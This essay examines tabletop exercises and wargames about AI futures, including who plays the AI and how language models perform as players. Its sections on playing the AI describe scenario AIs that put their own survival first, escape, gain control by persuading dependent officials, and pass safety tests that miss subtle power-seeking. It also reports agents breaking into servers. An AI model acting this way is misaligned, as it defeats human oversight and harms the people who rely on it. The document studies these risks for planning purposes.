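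Including a mix of participants didn't settle arguments about bias either. The Brennan Center took no position on how people should vote, but one participant wrote in *Here's How President Trump Would Run Roughshod Over Our Democracy*, in The New Republic, that the core conclusion was that everyone should turn out the vote for Kamala Harris and the Democrats. InfluenceWatch describes the project as left-of-center. Critics would have had less to object to if the organisers had published how many Trump supporters played Trump's officials.

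AI exercises have the same problem when safety advocates play officials who dismiss the risks. If an organiser manages to recruit one person who sincerely thinks the danger is exaggerated, that person should usually play the president or a company, where the belief affects decisions. A player in the role of a journalist can only criticise the race.

### Bringing in business and civil society

RAND has broadened the roles as well as the players. In its Business and Civil Society scenario, players act as leaders of companies and civil society organisations instead of members of a government committee. *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit* (Cibralic, Predd and Girven, 2026) draws on five tabletop exercises, interviews and a literature review.

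Mixed groups find useful roles for people a security committee would probably forget. Large buyers, investors and insurers could demand evidence of safety before signing a contract. Cloud providers could keep their own AI risk teams. Employers and unions could plan for workers who lose their jobs, and community organisations could give people credible information during a crisis.

These are practical ideas, and government wouldn't have to carry them out. But Cibralic and colleagues credit the main finding to the literature, the interviews and the games together, so it is hard to tell what the players added. People playing business and civil society leaders were also likely to find something for business and civil society to do. Seating an insurer and a union leader with officials who could ignore them would be a harder test. If the officials asked the insurer to withhold cover from a reckless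 company, that would be stronger evidence that the idea is useful to a government.

### How little people who disagree about AI risk move

None of these exercises measured whether opponents changed each other's minds. The Forecasting Research Institute measured this without role-play, in an adversarial collaboration, which is joint research by people who disagree. The study, published in 2024, brought together 22 people with very different views of the danger from AI.

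The concerned group were all experts in the field, and their median estimate was a 20% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The sceptics were mostly "superforecasters", people with an exceptional record of predicting world events, and their median estimate was 0.12%. The participants worked together to find questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds the most.

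Neither group moved substantially towards the other. One of the best questions they found was expected to close only about 5% of the gap, or one percentage point out of twenty. The groups were much closer when they considered the next thousand years. The concerned group gave a 40% chance, and the sceptics 30%, that AI would severely harm humanity in that time, a broader category that includes large falls in population and very low well-being.

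If weeks of structured argument moved people so little, two hours of role-play probably won't produce agreement. The exercise can still show which events the two sides would interpret differently. A facilitator might pause the game after an AI agent escapes and ask a concerned player and a sceptic what they would now advise the president. If they recommend the same action for different reasons, the committee can act without settling their dispute.

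The study also shows how easily differences in belief get mixed up with differences in profession, since the concerned participants were specialists and most of the sceptics were not. An organiser who seats six AI researchers with six generalist forecasters may get both differences at once and won't know which one caused an argument.

### What opposition costs

Arguments about the premise use up time, but organisers can limit them by telling players that the scenario is a condition of play and not a forecast, and by collecting objections in writing for the debrief. They can also look for sceptics who will accept the premise for an afternoon but disagree about what to do. Some of these arguments are worth the time, though. If an engineer says the AI in the scenario could not spread as fast as it does in the script, every plan based on that speed may be wrong.

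A group also has to combine its members' different views after hearing them. In *Group-level integrative complexity*, Brodbeck, Kugler and colleagues report a laboratory experiment with 12 groups of four students in each condition. Dissent helped groups distinguish more perspectives, and going back over the discussion step by step helped them combine those perspectives. A facilitator could pause for five minutes in each turn for this review, but in a two-hour exercise with two turns, the pauses would take up a twelfth of the session.

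Mixing people can cause friction even when they don't disagree about AI. Hong and Page, whose paper organisers might cite in favour of diverse groups, warn that groups of people with different identities often have more conflict, more trouble communicating and less trust.

A lone dissenter can also become a token. If eleven players expect AGI soon and one doesn't, she may have to speak for all sceptics, including those she disagrees with. The others may listen politely, change nothing, and later say the plan survived criticism. A second sceptic makes it harder to dismiss her view as a personal quirk. If the organisers can't find one, they could also assign someone to act as a critic. *Playing the new devil's advocate role in facilitated modelling processes* (2023) proposes a version of this role for facilitated sessions in which the participants see the problem in similar ways. Nemeth's experiments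 suggest keeping the real sceptic too. The report on the exercise should say what she objected to and whether the plan changed, because the list of participants doesn't show either.

Rivals may speak less freely in front of each other. An engineer might admit to colleagues that her company's safety test is easy to fool, but not with a competitor or a campaigner in the room. Political opponents also have to worry about how others will use the exercise. If a conservative has read that the main lesson of the Brennan Center's games was to vote for Harris, he has good reason to decline the next invitation.

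Organisers can let rivals oppose each other from separate rooms. Two AI companies, for example, could play the same scenario while a facilitator carries only their public announcements and official offers between them. This would prevent the side conversations in which players often make deals, but each company's staff could openly discuss how they would respond to a dangerous test result, which they would probably not do with the other company listening.

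## Who plays the AI, and whether AI systems can replace human players

An organiser who needs a sceptic, an insurer or a former Chinese official can try to recruit one, but nobody who plays a superintelligence can draw on experience of being one. The other players have never met one, so they have no real example to compare the performance with. The player must also represent something that is supposed to be more capable than any person.

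Adler, who played the AI in the session he describes, was about as well prepared as anyone. He is a former OpenAI safety researcher, according to the notes to an interview in *Scaling Laws* (Frazier and Adler, 2025). His character became more capable each round, including at training even more powerful systems, and he thought a real superintelligence would probably come up with better plans than any of his.

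Rolling dice to set the AI's goals solved part of the problem. Adler's character put its own survival ahead of doing what was right for humanity, though it wasn't evil. Most people can imagine being selfish, but it is much harder to imagine how a far more intelligent being would act selfishly. A facilitator can help by letting the player name a goal, such as winning over a government, and assuming that the AI finds a good way to reach it. But then the facilitator's rulings determine the AI's abilities. The player still has to choose the goals and keep track of a dozen people in half an hour, while a real system could deal with all of them at once.

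Weak plans make the AI look less dangerous, and generous rulings make it look more dangerous, than it would be. There is no reason to expect these errors to cancel out. A player can prepare by reading about how AI agents have behaved, such as the ones that broke into Hugging Face's servers in July 2026, though these accounts only cover agents that people caught.

### Facilitators, scripts and factions

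The facilitator could play the AI herself. She already knows everyone's secret actions, and no player has to give up another role. But she would decide both what the AI attempts, such as winning over the president's advisers, and whether it succeeds. Facilitators' beliefs already shaped the early games that Avin and colleagues ran, and they would matter even more here. Instead, a second person could decide whether the AI's moves succeed, or dice could determine it using odds fixed beforehand.

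A scripted AI does the same thing in every run. The rogue agents in RAND's Robot Insurgency scenario are scripted, so readers can compare how four committees responded to almost the same attack. However, scripted agents can't take advantage of a quarrel between two departments. Intelligence Rising has no AI character. Its dice rolls for safety are enough to study whether companies take the risk, but not what people do afterwards.

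One person can also play several AIs with different goals. In the "Optimal China" game, one person played all the AIs, and those with different system prompts (the standing instructions an operator gives an AI) often came into conflict. During a power struggle inside an American AI company, it became important who physically controlled the computers and could write those instructions.

One objection to this approach is that it still has far too few AIs. Copies of the same model can have different goals if their operators give them different instructions, so the world might contain thousands or millions of separate AI factions. People involved in the game replied that computing power was very unevenly distributed. The AIs in OpenAI's data centres, which had roughly the same instructions, made up 20% of all AIs at first and slightly more than 50% at one point. The five largest factions controlled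 about 90% of the world's computing power, money and access to powerful people. On this view, one to four factions are a reasonable approximation, along with many minor AIs that can cause trouble or raise the alarm.

A measure from economics helps to check this. It is 1 divided by the sum of the factions' squared shares, and it gives the number of equally large factions that would be just as concentrated. If the five largest factions begin with 20%, 20%, 20%, 15% and 15%, and the rest is split among very small ones, the result is about six. If one faction then grows to 50% and the next four have 10% each, it falls to about three and a half. The approximation is therefore better late in the game than at the start, when an alliance between AIs might matter more.

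If one person plays every AI faction, that player knows all the factions' plans, so two AIs that are supposed to distrust each other can't surprise each other. Giving the two largest factions to different players would fix this but require one more player. Organisers should probably do it when they want to know whether AIs would cooperate against humans, because otherwise one person decides whether they do.

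### How beliefs about the AI shape the ending

The player's theory of misalignment, meaning how an AI's goals might come to differ from what its developers wanted, can determine whether the humans get a warning. In "Optimal China", the AI sought power but kept to some ethical limits. The companies mainly tested for flagrant misbehaviour, which this AI would not have committed, so they found nothing. If the player had imagined a cruder AI, the same tests could have detected its misbehaviour, and the companies might have stopped in time. Participants could therefore draw opposite conclusions in the debrief about whether safety tests work, even though the companies ran the same tests in both cases.

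One of the AI's goals was to follow its developer's published rules, and for these the players used OpenAI's document on how its models should behave. Using it limits how freely the player can invent a character, though it assumes that future training makes AIs follow such rules.

Assumptions about persuasion may matter even more. In these games, a very persuasive but not yet superhumanly persuasive AI can effectively take control early, because by then everyone with power depends on AI advisers. Suppose the AI needs six officials to follow its advice, and each decides independently. If each has a 50% chance of following it, the chance that all six do is about 2%. If each has a 90% chance, it is about 53%. The facilitator's guess about how persuasive AI will be could therefore change the ending even if every human player behaved the same way.

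Real AI systems may be less persuasive than those in the games. But the other players know who is playing the AI, and they may trust that person less than a real minister would trust an AI adviser that has been right for months. Organisers could write down the AI's goals and its odds of persuading people before play, publish both with the results, and give the role to people with different theories about AI in different runs.

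### Language models as players

A language model could take the AI's role or any other. *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (2024) introduced Snow Globe, a system in which people, AI or both can carry out every stage of a text-based wargame. One of its test cases was a tabletop exercise about responding to an AI incident.

Today's models are no more superintelligent than human players, so a model cast as a superintelligent AI isn't fully playing its own role. It may also repeat what people have written about rogue AIs. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, report something similar from a set of Napoleonic wargames, in which France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever the state of the game's world.

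The more tempting use of AI models is to replace people who won't come. A model can play the Treasury secretary at any hour and has no reputation to protect. Cohen (2026), in *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, objects that even a model that mirrored human decisions in a wargame couldn't capture how weird people are. League and Dawson see the same quality as a problem, because no experiment can fully control for the backgrounds and moods of human players. Cohen's objection matters more in exploratory exercises than in experiments, because an odd player may find the surprising move.

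### The 2024 comparison with experts

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with 214 national security experts who played in 48 teams. The conference version (Lamparth and colleagues) reports 107 experts. The players advised the US president in a fictional 2026 crisis, in which small Chinese militia vessels confronted an American carrier group near the Taiwan Strait.

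In the first move, teams recommended a response and set rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. The researchers randomly varied the weapon's accuracy and how well its crew had trained. In the second move, teams learned that the president had used the weapon regardless of their advice and that a misfire had caused casualties among the militia. The researchers also randomly varied whether China then sought to escalate or to keep the status quo. This made eight combinations, with about six human teams for each.

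GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o received the same material. In each of 80 games per set-up, a single model wrote the whole conversation of a six-person team and then chose the team's actions. The table shows how closely the models' choices matched the experts'. The second column gives the number of actions, out of 21, for which the researchers found no significant difference in how often simulated and expert teams chose them.

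| Players | Actions with no significant difference | Aggressive in move two after an aggressive move one | Aggressive in move two after a de-escalatory move one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | – | 94% | 65% |
| GPT-3.5 | 16 | 98% | 85% |
| GPT-4 | 10 | 99% | 73% |
| GPT-4o | 9 | 100% | 86% |

GPT-3.5, the oldest model, matched the experts on the most actions, so a more capable model doesn't necessarily imitate experts better. But GPT-3.5 was also more willing than the other two to fire on the Chinese vessels, so the number of matching actions is a poor guide to how well a model imitates experts on the actions that matter. With only 48 human teams, some real differences may also have gone undetected.

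GPT-4 and GPT-4o also resembled the experts in that China's posture affected their choices, while the weapon's accuracy and the crew's training didn't. As with officials and students, though, two groups that respond similarly to a change in the scenario don't necessarily choose the same actions.

The conversations were the weakest part. The simulated players made short statements and rarely disagreed, which Lamparth and colleagues call a "farcical harmony", and instructions to discuss the options properly didn't help. The choices also didn't differ significantly between teams described as all strict pacifists and teams described as all aggressive sociopaths, so an organiser couldn't have relied on the models to replace both a cautious minister and a reckless one.

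These models are now several generations old. Lamparth and colleagues expected more capable models to hold better discussions, so newer ones may no longer show this harmony. The insensitivity to a player's character deserves more attention, because researchers still found versions of it in 2026.

### Role collapse in newer models

*Position* (Matlin, 2026) lists "role collapse" among the ways that wargames with language models fail. The name suggests that characters who should behave differently end up behaving like the same model. The president, the Chinese leader and the head of an AI company might have different titles and vocabularies but weigh every risk in the same careful way, so a game with twelve such characters would be closer to having one player than twelve.

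*The Chameleon's Limit* (2026) describes a closely related problem called persona collapse, in which a model is given many personas that should lead to different behaviour, but the differences disappear. Extra training aimed at personas didn't undo the collapse in the cases the researchers studied. They consider the training that makes models safe and helpful a plausible cause, but haven't proved it.

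Writing a longer biography for each character may make things worse. *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (2026) found that personas became more alike inside the model as the researchers added attributes. It also compared models with groups of people on political opinions, moral reasoning and how likeable websites were. Where the human groups disagreed strongly, the matching personas often didn't, and the correlations were weak or even negative. In other tasks, such as predicting clicks on emails, simple personas did better than detailed ones designed by experts.

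Judging websites and emails is very different from advising a president, and these comparisons were with demographic groups, not officials. A model might play a recognisable defence secretary because so much has been written about the office. As a simple check before relying on this, organisers could give a model the same decision fifty times as a chief executive who expects AGI within two years and fifty times as one who thinks it is decades away. If the decisions don't differ, the personas aren't affecting them. If they do, someone would still have to check whether real executives with those beliefs differ in the same way.

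Models from different companies, by contrast, seem to have distinct styles. Kenneth Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) discusses an earlier study of nearly 32,000 decisions in a repeated game where each player chooses to cooperate with or exploit the other. Google's Gemini played ruthlessly, OpenAI's models kept cooperating even when this badly hurt their results, and Anthropic's Claude played flexibly. Payne found striking parallels when newer models played in simulated nuclear crises. If an organiser has one company's model play Washington and another's play Beijing, the result may therefore reflect differences between the models more than differences between the governments. Using the same model for both removes the differences between models but makes role collapse more of a concern.

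### Where escalation comes from

Earlier research suggested that models are dangerously aggressive. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024) found that models acting independently tended to escalate and got into arms races. In *Shall we play a game?* (2026), Payne writes that his models produced about 760,000 words of strategic reasoning and attempted deception and intimidation. They could signal one intention and then do something else, and they remembered when an opponent had shocked them. According to League and Dawson, tactical nuclear weapons were used in 95% of his simulations.

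League and Dawson, of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, expected to see the same when they gave AI players a border dispute between two nuclear powers, Red and Blue. In the first version, the players set their own aims and avoided war, though they staged nuclear demonstrations. In the second, Red had new tactical nuclear weapons, and the players again avoided war, without demonstrations. In the third, League and Dawson told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons.

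They conclude that escalation may come from the objectives a game sets rather than from the model's disposition. They ran each version only a few times, so they can't be sure. Their game also differed from Payne's in letting players invent moves instead of choosing from a menu. Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie offer another explanation, that models are trained on writing about nuclear strategy that contains much more about coercion than about de-escalation.

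Lamparth and colleagues' results provide some evidence that instructions matter. They ran their game with and without the president's three priorities, which were to protect American service members, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalation. Adding the priorities made GPT-3.5 more likely to fire at Chinese vessels, despite the instruction to avoid escalation. GPT-4 and GPT-4o didn't fire more often, but they chose some of the options for holding fire less often.

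League and Dawson propose to distinguish between the explanations by keeping the model and the scenario fixed while varying whether players have a set goal and whether they choose from a menu. They estimate that a few hundred runs across the four versions would be enough. With 400 runs, half with a set goal and half without, there would be about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 14 percentage points in how often players escalate.

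When the organisers of an AI futures exercise tell the player for China to "win the AI race", they are choosing what kind of China the exercise portrays, whether the player is a person or a model. If China then behaves recklessly, the organisers can't treat that as a finding about China.

### What a thousand runs can and can't fix

Using models as players removes the scheduling problem. League and Dawson expect models to complete hundreds of runs in hours, while human games would take months to produce dozens, and every word is recorded. An organiser could change one belief held by one player and keep everything else the same, which is almost impossible with people. Questions that would need 117 human runs, such as who should play the chief executive, would take an afternoon.

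However, repetition only removes random error. Suppose real chief executives would deploy a risky system 30% of the time, and a model playing them deploys 50% of the time. After n runs, the typical error in the estimate is

√(b² + p(1 − p)/n)

where b is the model's bias, here 0.2, and p is how often the model deploys, here 0.5. After ten runs, the error is about 25 percentage points. After a thousand, it is still 20. Ten runs with actual chief executives would have an error of only about 14 points.

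But organisers rarely get actual chief executives. If human stand-ins deploy 45% of the time, ten runs with them have a typical error of about 22 points, slightly worse than the thousand runs with the model. League and Dawson are right that models should be judged against real human play, not perfection. But nobody knows how biased the stand-ins or the model would be on a decision about AGI, because no chief executive has yet faced one. Running models from several companies would show how much the models disagree, but they could all be wrong in the same direction.

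An article in Defense One (2025) argues that AI is fairly safe to use in wargames when people can check its results against what they already know, and riskiest in a new game about a poorly understood problem. Many AI futures exercises are of the second kind.

Matlin would not let any wargame that uses language models inform planning, policy or crisis response without an auditable safety case, which is a documented argument that a particular use is safe enough, backed by evidence outsiders can check. In an open-ended game, a model may write both what a player attempts and what happens as a result, so a mistake in one can make the other look reasonable. Matlin also warns of opaque adjudication, escalation caused by the adjudicator, failures of imagination and "decision laundering", which presumably means passing off a choice as the result of a neutral simulation. Matlin thinks that ordinary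 benchmarks can't supply the evidence for a safety case, and that the proper use of these games today is to stress-test AI agents that might influence real decisions.

In War on the Rocks (2026), Panda and Reddie call it a category error to treat games played only by models as wargames, because wargaming is a method for studying how people think. League and Dawson answer that future decision-makers may be teams of people and AI. Their argument is strongest for roles that would involve AI in real life. If the person playing the president has a language model as an adviser, organisers can watch when she follows its advice, though she may find the advice easier to resist if the model is weaker than the AI in the scenario.

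Other kinds of AI may play well without imitating anyone. The US Marine Corps scheduled a tournament from December 1, 2026 to April 1, 2027 in which service members face an AI opponent in simulated battles with drone swarms and carrier groups. Harper (2026) reports in *Military service members to square off against AI in 'Mindgame' tournament* that the opponent relies on computational game theory, and that a language model only helps players review their games afterwards. Such a system can be hard to beat when software defines the moves and their effects, but a cabinet argument over whether to shut down data centres has no such rules.

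An AI that plays an adversary government has to act like that government as well as play skillfully. After its Arctic game, the National Security Institute concluded that future systems would have to include leadership dynamics, institutional limits and strategic culture to behave realistically. People who know a government from the inside can supply some of this knowledge, so exercises that use AI models still need to recruit them.

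For now, the safest time for organisers to use models is before the exercise. A few hundred automated runs could show that a scenario ends in the first turn, or that one company always wins, before officials spend time playing it. Models could also help when nobody is available to play a minister. The organisers could have a model make the minister's decisions, then ask someone who has held the office which ones are wrong and why. This takes much less of that person's time than playing, and the corrections would be more useful than the model's decisions.
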